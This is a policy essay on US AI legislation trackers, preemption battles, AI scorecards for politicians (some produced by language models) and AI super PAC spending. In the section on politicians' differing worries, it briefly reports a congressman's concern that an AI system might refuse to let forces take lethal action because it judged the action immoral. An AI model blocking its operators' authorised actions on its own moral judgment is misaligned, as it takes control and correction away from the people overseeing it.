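Definitions matter most for small categories. AI Policy Tracker (2026), a website that names no author, labels a state bill "frontier governance" if it imposes at least one of four things on developers of the most capable systems:

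- tests of a model's capabilities before release
- audits by an independent party
- duties that increase with computing power or capability
- reports of incidents to the state

Connecticut's 2026 law adopted only whistleblower protections from California's law, so it would probably not be labeled a frontier AI law, although Engine describes it as regulating frontier developers. The number of states with a frontier AI law is therefore three or four, depending on the definition.

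Finally, tracker entries need regular updating. The American Action Forum updates its tracker every two weeks, and AI Policy Tracker updates monthly and also when a governor signs or vetoes a bill. Checking a bill's status is easier than checking its content, which amendments can change completely. In August 2025 Colorado enacted SB 25B-004, which CAID counts as a new law requiring disclosure and impact assessments for automated decisions. Gluck and colleagues say the same law delayed Colorado's 2024 AI act by five months. CAID also lists the delay, so its account of the new duties probably comes from an earlier version of the bill.

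Some trackers turn their entries into scores. AI Policy Tracker ranks states by giving three points for each enacted law and one for each bill past its first committee, and subtracting one for each veto. It then adjusts for how recent the laws are and how many subjects they cover. Before these adjustments, a state with no laws and four pending bills past their first committee scores 4, while a state with one law, however strict, scores 3. The ranking rewards legislative activity and doesn't measure how well states protect consumers.

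### Who makes the trackers, and for whom

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) gets much of its money from the legislatures it serves. Legislators and legislative staff use its lists to see what other states are trying, so a broad list suits them.

MultiState, a lobbying firm, tracks bills for hundreds of paying clients. According to its free public page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, its definition of AI combines the interests of all those clients. The definition includes autonomous vehicles, facial recognition, committees that study AI, and funding for AI education.

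The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) depends on its members, who mostly work on compliance, and on the training it sells them. Its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) covers only bills that apply to private companies across sectors, leaving out government use of AI and laws for a single industry. It lists only a handful of signed laws, but it shows which duties each one imposes, such as incident reporting or a right to appeal, which is more useful to a compliance officer than a total.

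FPF is a nonprofit funded by companies and foundations. Its staff look for bills likely to create compliance work for companies that develop or use AI. Steptoe's tracker similarly serves the firm's clients by listing the bills its lawyers consider relevant, with the date of each bill's latest vote. The American Action Forum, which leans towards free markets, covers only Congress, so its list can't be compared with the state totals.

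These organisations can do their jobs without inflating their counts, but a broad total makes a tracker look thorough and gets quoted more often.

### Why the counts for 2025 differ

The table also includes figures from the Transparency Coalition (2025) and the count of enacted laws from Brennen's centre at New York University. The NCSL figure comes from Gluck and colleagues' reanalysis of the NCSL's list.

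| Source | State AI bills introduced in 2025 | Counted as enacted | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 145 | Almost anything related to AI |
| NCSL, in Gluck and colleagues | 1,033 | Not given | Bills on AI in schools, courts, crime, health, business and more |
| Transparency Coalition | Nearly 600 | 73 by late October | "AI-related" bills |
| Brennen | Not given | 159 | AI laws, with 37 data centre laws counted separately |
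| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20, of which governors had signed 11 | Bills likely to affect private companies |

FPF's total is about a sixth of MultiState's because FPF's staff left out bills that merely mention AI, bills that change criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing and public education. They kept bills on government use of AI that were likely to affect companies selling to the government.

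The narrow count also misses bills that place duties on companies. Gluck and colleagues applied their own test to NCSL's list and found 295 bills that set obligations for industry. About 160 of FPF's 210 bills meet the same test. Most of the difference probably comes from the subjects FPF excludes, such as elections and housing, though a landlord who uses rent-setting software would want the housing bills on the list.

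Other sources report different counts from NCSL's work. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan cite NCSL for 589 bills on the private sector in 2025, up from 86 in 2023. PYMNTS (2025), a business news site, reported about 450 out of roughly 1,000. A bill can concern private companies without imposing duties on them, for example by offering a tax credit, which may explain much of the gap between 295 and 589. The counts may also date from different points in the year.

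The share of bills that became law is no more reliable. FPF reports that legislatures enacted about 9 percent of its 210 bills, but the 210 include bills that deal only with government use of AI, and the 20 enacted bills do not. Those 20 are 12.5 percent of the roughly 160 bills with duties for industry. FPF also counted a bill as enacted once both chambers had passed it, and nine of the 20 were still waiting for a governor's decision. California's governor later vetoed at least one of these, the LEAD for Kids Act. The 11 signed bills are about 7 percent of the roughly 160.

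Whether a count includes unsigned bills also changes which party seems to be regulating AI. Republicans sponsored six of the ten signed bills on FPF's list that have a named sponsor, or 60 percent. Democrats sponsored all nine unsigned bills, so including those lowers the Republican share to 32 percent.

Brennen's centre counted 159 laws and MultiState counted 145, even though MultiState describes its definition as broad and Brennen's centre counts data centre laws separately. The counts therefore depend on more than the breadth of the definition. For example, two careful teams can disagree about whether a budget act with one paragraph on AI is an AI law.

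### Bills, laws and duties in 2026

Engine published its count of more than 1,500 bills in June, as most legislatures were finishing their sessions. The count suggests that legislators introduced more AI bills than in 2025, but MultiState's count of 1,208 for that year isn't a reliable baseline for Engine's.

The number of new laws did not rise with the number of bills in the first half of 2026. Brennen counted 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July, against 121 by the same date in 2025. Twenty-nine states had enacted at least one, down from 39. Ten of the remaining 21 states were still in session, including California, which enacts many AI laws late in the year, so the total will rise by the end of the year.

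Even fewer laws place duties on companies that build or sell AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 state laws from 2023 to 2025, in 14 states, that directly or indirectly affect private developers and users of AI. By comparison, MultiState counted 244 AI laws in 2024 and 2025 alone. The clearest additions in 2026 are the 14 chatbot laws, Illinois's frontier law, and at least six laws that limit how health insurers use AI. Insurers mostly buy AI from others, so these six laws affect developers only indirectly.

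A company that develops AI therefore has to deal with dozens of laws, not hundreds.

### The bill count as an argument for preemption

Supporters of preemption use the large totals to argue that state regulation is out of control. A draft of President Trump's executive order on state AI laws, leaked in November 2025, warned that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. Engine cites 1,500 bills at the start of its case against inconsistent state rules.

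The count is poor evidence for that argument, because bills that fail have no legal effect. MultiState itself warns that, on average, less than 15 percent of bills introduced in state legislatures become law. Its total also includes bills that opponents of regulation support, such as right-to-compute bills and bills creating "sandboxes", which let companies test products under relaxed rules. If every state adopted ALEC's right-to-compute model, the count would go up by dozens while regulation became lighter.

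A few incompatible laws are enough to support the argument from compliance costs, so it does not need a high bill count. Companies also have to monitor bills that might pass and lobby against those they dislike. But the relevant evidence for the argument is which laws conflict and how much it costs to comply, and no bill tracker measures either.

The total number of bills is also a poor measure of what some federal proposals would displace. Frontier and foundation models account for about 3 percent of the entries in FPF's breakdown of its 2025 list, so a federal law that displaced only state rules on catastrophic risk would leave nearly all of the 1,000 or 1,500 bills untouched.

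### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all their AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. The moratorium would have covered laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", with a few exemptions, as quoted in MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*.

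The Senate's Byrd Rule limits what such a budget bill can contain, so Senate Republicans turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort, agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's laws on children and musicians. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate struck it on 1 July by 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

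The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, and Cruz, its main advocate, voted with the majority. By then the moratorium had clearly lost, and senators who still wanted preemption had nothing to gain by defending it. A scorecard that used this vote would give Cruz the same mark as the moratorium's strongest opponents. Opponents of preemption often cite the result, but it shows only that this version could not pass that night.

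In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but that also failed amid opposition from both parties.

### The executive order and its list of "onerous" laws

President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some funding from the federal broadband programme.

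According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, the order told the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that listed the ones it considered onerous. This would in effect be an official tracker, with much more at stake than a private one, because a state could lose federal money if its law was listed. S&P Global Market Intelligence expected the evaluation to guide the Justice Department's lawsuits.

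The evaluation was due on 11 March 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the department had not published it six weeks later. The Institute for Law & AI had presumed that the list would include Colorado's 2024 law, but Colorado replaced that law in May. If the department had published a list with that law on time, it would have been out of date within about two months.

The drop from 39 states to 29 suggests that the threat may have discouraged states from legislating, but Brennen found no obvious difference between the states that had passed AI laws by July and those that had not. About 61 percent of the states under full Republican control had passed them, as had 69 percent of those under full Democratic control. If states feared losing broadband money, those with the most to lose should have held back. The states without new AI laws did have more broadband money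 on average, $921 million against $742 million. But once California passed a law, as Brennen expected, the averages would reverse, to $780 million and $874 million, so the comparison is weak evidence of the order's effect.

The order may have had more effect on subject matter. It exempted laws on child safety and data centres from its effort to override state laws, and states were very active on both subjects in 2026. Brennen notes that both would probably have drawn attention anyway.

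### Federal proposals in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Its director, Alan Butler, had likewise objected to the executive order, arguing that a president cannot eliminate state laws.

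Congress clearly can preempt state laws, so its bills matter more. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the Great American AI Act, the draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But he judged it harmful on balance as written, because it would displace so many state laws.

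On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its preemption of state law is narrower than the draft's and, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), matches the parts of AI governance that the bill covers. States could not impose new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

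Those three areas are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the bill would still affect most of what AI safety groups have won in the states.

On 19 November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law sets a minimum. State laws that protect people more would stay in force, and the federal law would override weaker ones. It is not yet clear who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Illinois's audit, for example, checks whether a company followed its own safety plan. A federal audit with a different purpose could be stricter in some ways and weaker in others.

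As of late November 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws in general.

### The piracy bills of 2012

Campaigners trying to stop a bill need to know each member's position, which a bill tracker doesn't show. The best-known position tracker is the one ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, kept for the Stop Online Piracy Act and its Senate counterpart.

The two bills would have allowed court orders against foreign websites accused of piracy, including orders to cut off their payments and advertising. Technology companies and civil liberties groups opposed them. On 18 January 2012 the English Wikipedia and many other sites shut down for a day and urged visitors to contact Congress. ProPublica's list had 80 supporters and 31 opponents when the protest began, and 65 supporters and 101 opponents a day later. Congressional leaders shelved both bills on 20 January.

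The number of supporters fell by only 15 while the number of opponents rose by 70, so most of the new opponents were members who had not been on the list, rather than former supporters. Some had probably opposed the bills already but saw no reason to say so until people started calling, and others decided that day. ProPublica may also have found more positions because so many members were issuing statements. Even after the protest, about 370 of the 535 members of Congress had no recorded position.

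The blackout is the obvious cause of the rush of statements, which a list can't have produced alone. ProPublica's list could have helped by showing callers which members were undecided, and by showing members that colleagues were shifting and that opposition had become safe. Separating these effects from the protest's would have required publicising the positions of some undecided members, chosen at random, and not others, much as the researchers in Uganda did with grades. Nobody did that, so the list is good evidence of how fast members took public positions but weak evidence that a list can influence them.

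### NoAILawBan.org and the state lawmakers' letters

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group, used similar tools against preemption. MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, describes NoAILawBan.org as a live tracker of "lawmakers and thought leaders" who had spoken out against the proposal. Unlike ProPublica's list, which covered both sides, the tracker includes only opponents, so it can't show whether they outnumber supporters, and its total can normally only grow. It does show members who worry about being alone how many others have opposed the proposal.

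A list like this also records positions on only one proposal. ARI's president, Brad Carson, opposed the 2025 moratorium but saw room for a debate on preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework. A legislator with the same view would be on the list in 2025 but might support a narrower bill a year later without changing position.

ARI also organised letters from state lawmakers to Congress:

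| Letter | Proposal it opposed | Signers | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | 260, from all 50 states | 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats, 1 independent |
| November 2025 | Preemption in the defence bill | "Over 290", from 43 states | 103 Republicans, 176 Democrats, 1 independent |
| Summer 2026 | Great American AI Act | Over 200, from 42 states | Not given |

The party figures for November add up to 280, ten fewer than the headline total. The number of Republicans fell between the first two letters while the number of Democrats rose. Republicans may have become more reluctant to oppose the White House, or ARI may have asked different people.

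State lawmakers have an interest in keeping their own powers. Only 3 or 4 percent of the roughly 7,400 signed each letter, so the letters don't show what the rest think. Still, the even party split among the June 2025 signers gave Republican senators useful evidence that opposition to the moratorium wasn't simply opposition to the president.

The November letter presents the states' activity as a response to constituents who report scams, risks to children and trouble at work, while supporters of preemption see more than 1,000 bills as a sign of excess. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* quotes a narrower legal argument from the 2026 letter. The signers argued that the clause covered any law related to the development of any AI model, so companies could use it in court against laws on copyright, discrimination or child abuse material that Congress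 had not meant to affect.

The moratorium failed four weeks after the first letter, but the letter was only one of many pressures. Forty state attorneys general had also written, the Byrd Rule was an obstacle, and Blackburn had her own reasons to break with Cruz. The case that a letter had an effect is stronger in 2026. ARI and its allies gathered thousands of petition signatures against the draft's preemption clause in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, and a Massachusetts state senator was one of the letter's two leaders. The version that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July was narrower. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who supports the new bill, credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the improvement.

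That is a supporter's account, and private negotiations could have had the same result. The later move to floor preemption is even harder to credit to the campaign, because it came after an election that gave Trahan's party control of the House.

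## How AI safety groups grade politicians

ProPublica's 2012 list only had to record where members of Congress stood on two bills. Grading politicians on AI as a whole takes more evidence, and the 2025 votes on sexual deepfakes and the moratorium provide very little because they were so lopsided.

Graders have gained little new evidence since then. According to Beecher Local's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* (2025), Republicans dropped a ban on state AI rules from the annual defence bill in December 2025, so members did not have to vote on it. By mid-2026, Legisletter's *AI Regulation* listed one AI bill that had become law, one that had passed the Senate and dozens more that members had introduced. In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on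 action* (2026) reported.

Graders therefore rely on campaign websites, sponsored bills, public statements and questionnaires. Politicians can supply most of this evidence at almost no cost.

### Websites and awards

The Center for AI Policy, an AI safety group that lobbied Congress for strong safety laws, graded candidates in the 2024 elections with traffic lights. For its *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024), the group checked the websites of 30 candidates in late August, including the four people on the two main presidential tickets and 26 Senate candidates in 13 states. Red meant that the website didn't mention AI, yellow that it mentioned AI without a specific policy, and green that it had at least one specific proposal.

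The lights show whether a candidate had published a policy, so a candidate who promised to license AI developers and one who promised to repeal every AI rule would both get green. The center said it neither approved nor disapproved of anyone's position, and it urged voters to ask candidates with a red light what they would do.

Anyone can repeat this test by opening the websites, which isn't possible with most scorecards. But voters who see a green light from a group that campaigns for AI safety will probably think the group approves of the candidate, and a candidate can turn a red light green by adding one paragraph to their website.

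The center's executive director, Green-Lowe, later warned that it would have to shut down within 30 days without new funding. LCV's scores are useful partly because it has published them for more than fifty years. AI safety groups are young and often depend on a few donors, so many may never publish a second scorecard to compare with the first.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group behind the state lawmakers' letters, gave only praise. MacKenzie (2024), in *ARI Recognizes 2024 Responsible AI Champions*, announced four winners, two from each party:

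- Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, for a bill to authorise the federal AI Safety Institute, among others
- Todd Young, a Republican senator, who led the same bill with her
- Don Beyer, a Democratic representative, for a bill on reporting AI incidents
- Michael McCaul, a Republican representative, for a bill to keep advanced AI from foreign adversaries through export controls

ARI benefits from giving no failing grades because it lobbies the members it would have to fail. But voters learn nothing from its award about the other 531 members of Congress. ARI also treats export controls and incident reporting as the same kind of achievement, although a member can support one and oppose the other.

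### Grading by language model

Language models have made it cheap to grade every member of Congress. *What Washington Says About AGI*, which Zephaniah Roe published in January 2026, surveys all of them and would cost about $300 to repeat. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Roe used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members from those findings on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. On the China scale, 0 meant a member didn't consider China relevant to AI, and 100 meant China was the only motive for the member's position.

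GPT-4o can give different scores for the same member, so Roe averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. If the model gives a 60 percent probability to a score of 90 and a 40 percent probability to a score of 30, the member's score is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66. The average varies less than a single answer, but it makes a member whose record the model can't interpret look like a moderate.

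Roe left out of the analysis 151 members from whom Claude found no substantial quotes on AI. Roe named 21 members who took AGI seriously, split almost evenly between the parties. Seven of them, six Republicans and the Democrat Elissa Slotkin, were concerned only or mostly with losing a race to China. Of ARI's four champions, only Beyer was among the 21.

The AI Risk Record, which Oz Amram announced in November 2026, gives letter grades instead. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) reports that 42 senators in the next Congress and 120 House members have earned an A or a B by making statements that take catastrophic risk seriously. The site also tracks members' positions on four safety topics. Claude graded everyone first. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade and changed a few, but reviewed the House less thoroughly.

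Amram found the totals encouraging and thought that Congress could act in 2027. The increase from 21 names in January to 162 in November doesn't measure a change of opinion, though, because believing that AGI is coming is a different test from taking catastrophic risk seriously. The House total is also less reliable than the Senate one. The 42 senators with good grades fall well short of the 60 votes that most contested bills need.

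A similar site, DConAI, covers more topics and charts support over time. Both sites draw on posts from X (formerly Twitter). Amram believed that DConAI's grades had received less human review, and had contacted its makers about merging the projects. A merger would save work, but it would prevent people from comparing two sets of grades made separately, which is one of the few ways to check them.

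OpenPolicyAI's *All Politicians* shows how badly an automated scorecard can go wrong. It scores all 100 senators from 0 to 100 percent on "AI governance alignment" and gives a confidence level for each score. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader, tie for first with 100 percent.

Further down, 34 senators have exactly 80 percent. They include Bernie Sanders, who wants a moratorium on AI data centres, and Cindy Hyde-Smith, a conservative Republican from Mississippi. For 27 of the 34, the confidence level is between 44 and 48 percent. Another eight senators, including Ted Cruz and two Democrats, Tammy Baldwin and Tina Smith, have a score of 30 with 26 percent confidence. The program probably produces these repeated scores when it has found little evidence. Cruz led the fight for the moratorium on state AI laws, so a working search would have found plenty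 about him.

Graders who choose close votes can make legislators look more extreme than they are. This site instead makes senators who disagree look identical.

### Journalists and voter guides

People outside the AI safety movement have also tried to sort politicians, mostly by the broader question of whether they are for or against AI. In mid-2026, Anusha Mathur, an assistant editor at NOTUS, used statements and bills to sort 256 members into three groups. (Mathur's party counts add up to 255.) Members who had sponsored safeguards or spoken sceptically were generally "critical", those who had called for deregulation to advance AI were "positive", and the rest were "mixed". Nearly 60 percent of Democrats were critical and nearly 70 percent of Republicans were positive. Fewer than 15 percent of each party were in the opposite group.

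Mathur then emailed every member to ask if they agreed with their classification. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Staff for many Democrats objected that "critical" was too simple, and Mathur moved about a dozen of those members to "mixed". Without those changes, about 68 percent of Democrats would have been classified as critical, nearly the same as the share of Republicans classified as positive.

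Mathur had classified Dave Min, a California Democrat, as critical because Min warned at a roundtable that failing to deal with AI's effects could lead to a revolution. After the email, Min's office sent a statement that praised AI's innovation and mentioned its challenges, and Mathur changed his classification too. Members may know their own views better than a reporter does, but a member who has just learned of a grade also has a reason to write whatever will improve it.

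Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard, published in September 2026, covers 537 members. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises Newsweek's reporting, the scorecard uses votes, sponsored bills and public statements, and scores subjects such as jobs, safety and national security separately. Higher scores mean more enthusiasm for AI. On data centres, Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

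Newsweek scored every member, while Roe had usable quotes for only about 380 and Mathur for 256. Newsweek may have found evidence that Roe and Mathur missed, but it probably had very little evidence for many of its scores.

The Center for Humane Technology (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology, left the grading to voters. Its guide to the midterms lists five questions to ask a candidate, on regulation, jobs, companies' liability, children's use of chatbots and local communities' say over AI. It marks sample answers green, yellow or red. A green answer shows that the candidate understands the problem and has workable solutions. In a red answer, the candidate dismisses the problem and may repeat the industry's arguments.

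Both this guide and the Center for AI Policy's scorecard use traffic-light colours, but with different meanings. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy would have rated a candidate green if their website had a detailed plan to abolish state AI laws, whereas a voter using the 2026 guide would probably mark the same candidate red.

### Five senators compared

The table sets OpenPolicyAI's scores beside other graders' verdicts on five senators.

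| Senator | OpenPolicyAI score (confidence) | Other verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Van Hollen, Democrat | 79 (52) | A from Amram; not among Roe's 21 |
| Chuck Schumer, Democrat | 78 (62) | B from Amram; not among Roe's 21 |
| Josh Hawley, Republican | 78 (74) | Takes both AGI and its dangers seriously, according to Roe |
| Pete Ricketts, Republican | 64 (55) | Takes AGI seriously but worries only about China, according to Roe |
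| Todd Young, Republican | 55 (67) | An ARI champion; not among Roe's 21 |

The graders roughly agree on Hawley, one of the few Republicans who criticise AI strongly. Van Hollen and Schumer are one point apart on OpenPolicyAI, but Amram gave them different letter grades. Amram contrasted the two because Van Hollen was challenging Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats. Van Hollen has said that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today". He may be absent from Roe's list in January because his views changed, because he had said less about AI by then, or because Claude missed something.

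The groups disagree most clearly about Young. ARI honoured him for his legislation, but OpenPolicyAI ranks him below Bernie Moreno, the Ohio Republican whom the crypto industry helped to elect. Moreno's 80 looks like one of the site's default scores.

The graders measure different things, which a letter grade doesn't show. ARI counted legislative work, Amram and Roe looked for beliefs about extreme risks, and OpenPolicyAI lists the five parts of its score only as P1 to P5. Even if they all applied their criteria perfectly, they could disagree about Young, who might be an effective author of AI bills without thinking that AI threatens humanity.

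### Errors in grading what politicians say

A commenter on Roe's post who had recently started working in policy warned that the politicians who explain a problem best are sometimes the most beholden to interest groups. A senator can express alarm about AI and then vote against every bill that addresses it, since each has some flaw to object to.

Cosponsorships are a little harder to fake than statements, but they don't solve the problem. Reason, a libertarian magazine, names 12 cosponsors of Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. They include Hassan and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican. OpenPolicyAI scored Hassan at 100 and Lee at 30, while Mathur used Lee as an example of a member who favours AI, because Lee had argued for easier permits for AI infrastructure. Lee can consistently want more data centres and no chatbot companions for children. A single grade for "AI" has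 to combine the two positions, and no choice of weights is obviously right.

Graders also have to decide how to treat politicians who have said nothing on the subject. Roe left silent members out. The Center for AI Policy gave silent candidates a red light, which was fair because its lights showed only whether a candidate had spoken. OpenPolicyAI seems to give silent politicians a numerical score. Baldwin's 30 probably means "nothing found", but readers can only guess this if they notice the low confidence level.

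Politicians may also be worried about different things. The Office of Rep. Min posted a report of a quiet meeting where members of both parties discussed their fears about AI. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive government data to chatbots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. A keyword search would record both men as concerned about AI without distinguishing between their concerns.

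China causes the most confusion of this kind. A member who believes powerful AI is coming and fears losing the race to build it may use much the same language about danger as a member who wants everyone to slow down. Roe tried to separate the two by telling GPT-4o that the risk had to be to humanity and "not just the US". Without such a rule, a grader will give good marks for concern to members who want a faster race.

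Models also make mistakes. Roe checked many of Claude's quotes and found at least one minor error, and described GPT-4o's scores as reasonable but noisy. One misquotation in a survey of hundreds of politicians is a good record for research, but it matters more on a public scorecard, where the misquoted politician can use it to dismiss all the other grades.

Amram has a person review a model's grades, which is better than no review, but reviewers who see a grade first tend to accept it. A stronger check would be to have two people grade a sample of members from the quotes alone, then report how often they agreed with each other and with the model. Neither Amram nor Roe reports these agreement rates.

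Both projects used Claude, Anthropic's model, to collect evidence on politicians who will decide how to regulate Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this changed any grade, but a politician with a bad grade could ask whether it did. Repeating the work with models from several companies would be an easy way to find out.

A staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, has also used the method, according to *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), a Newsweek article that draws on reporting by The Washington Sun. The staffer built a program, largely with Claude, that went through 114,647 posts by lawmakers and journalists. One of its memos recommended that Jeffries respond to a former Anthropic researcher's public warning with hearings "rather than a bill". It also advised him not to echo the researcher, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries' office said that he hadn't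 known about the program and had never used its material.

Few voters will have heard of sites this new, and voters often assume that an unfamiliar group shares their views. The sites' grades are most useful to people who already follow AI policy and can look up the quotes behind them.

### The money behind the grades

Politicians may care a lot about the judgment of a group that also spends money on campaigns, while they have little reason to fear a letter grade on a small website. The AI safety group that does this is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organisation headed by Brad Carson, who was ARI's president when it named its champions. It has three affiliated super PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both.

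Public First Action asks candidates for Congress, governor and state attorney general to fill in a questionnaire, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*. It covers transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblowers and the balance between federal and state rules. A questionnaire can reach candidates who have never mentioned AI in public, and everyone answers the same questions. But candidates know that a group with millions to spend will read their answers, so some will write what they think it wants to hear.

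The group's first advertisements, in February 2026, show that it rewards politicians for more than concern about catastrophe. One supported two bills by Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, on children's online safety and a national AI framework. Its Republican super PAC backed Ricketts, who wants to keep advanced chips from foreign adversaries. Roe had placed Ricketts among those who worried only about China, so a candidate can fit the graders' criteria poorly and still get the donors' support.

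Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spends on the other side. It wants a single national framework instead of what it calls a patchwork of state laws. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. The two groups are closer on policy than their advertisements suggest. Both support some safeguards, especially for children, and Carson accepts preemption if Congress passes a comprehensive federal law.

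Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, and news reports often describe the super PACs as Anthropic's. A spokesman told CNBC that the gift was restricted to educating the public about AI policy and could not pay for political work. The restriction has a limited effect because the gift frees other donations for elections. Public First Action doesn't disclose its other donors, although Carson said they included employees of OpenAI and Google.

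Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, became the main test when he ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Pro-safety super PACs spent $19 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, according to Fortune (2026). Leading the Future supports the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed, but CNBC reports that it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger one.

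Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, whom no AI company had spent heavily to elect. Lasher promised on election night not to take cues from either company. Leading the Future defeated its target but gained no obvious ally, and Public First Action lost its most expensive race.

Before the primary, Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology money, argued that both sides would spend so much on one seat because the winning side could use the result to threaten other candidates. White expected one junior member to have little effect on AI law, according to *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public. If White is right, each network has a strong interest in appearing to win.

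### Why win rates mislead

By July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters, according to CNBC. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing favourites, and many of the winners would probably have won without the money. One of Leading the Future's first successes was Jessica Steinmann in Texas, who had Donald Trump's endorsement, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The network then entered primaries in three reliably Republican districts, and Fox News reported that Trump had endorsed its candidate in two of them.

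Suppose a super PAC backs 20 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and five who each have a 50 percent chance. If its money has no effect, it should expect 19.6 + 2.5 = 22.1 wins out of 25, a rate of 88 percent. If its money raises the five close candidates' chances to 60 percent, a large effect, it should expect 22.6 wins, or 90 percent. A reader who sees only the win rate could not tell whether the money had a large effect or none.

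Judging the effect requires looking at the close races and the money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) examined both the morning after the November elections. Most of the races that crypto and AI super PACs spent on were for safe seats, but nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive ones. The side they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

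White's figures combine two industries, so they don't show how the AI networks did alone. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

Public First stands to benefit from that reading, and the results don't establish it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so Republicans in close races tended to lose regardless of who paid for their ads. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats. It may have, but Republicans without AI money also lost, and most AI super PAC ads were about other subjects, such as healthcare and the cost of living. The November losses and the earlier wins are equally weak evidence of the money's effect.

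To estimate the effect, a researcher would have to compare the networks' candidates with similar candidates in similar districts who got no such money. Even if the money changed few results, members of Congress might still avoid a position that could bring $8 million of hostile advertising, as long as they believed the advertising would hurt them. That belief may have weakened by the autumn. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported in late October that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

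### Trackers of AI money

Several sites track this spending, much as bill trackers follow legislation. The AI Vote Guide is meant for ordinary voters. Its announcement post, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, lists 25 federal candidates with confirmed AI super PAC money, seven networks, and five states where companies such as Meta were spending on legislative races. The guide takes its data from federal filings and news reports and endorses no one.

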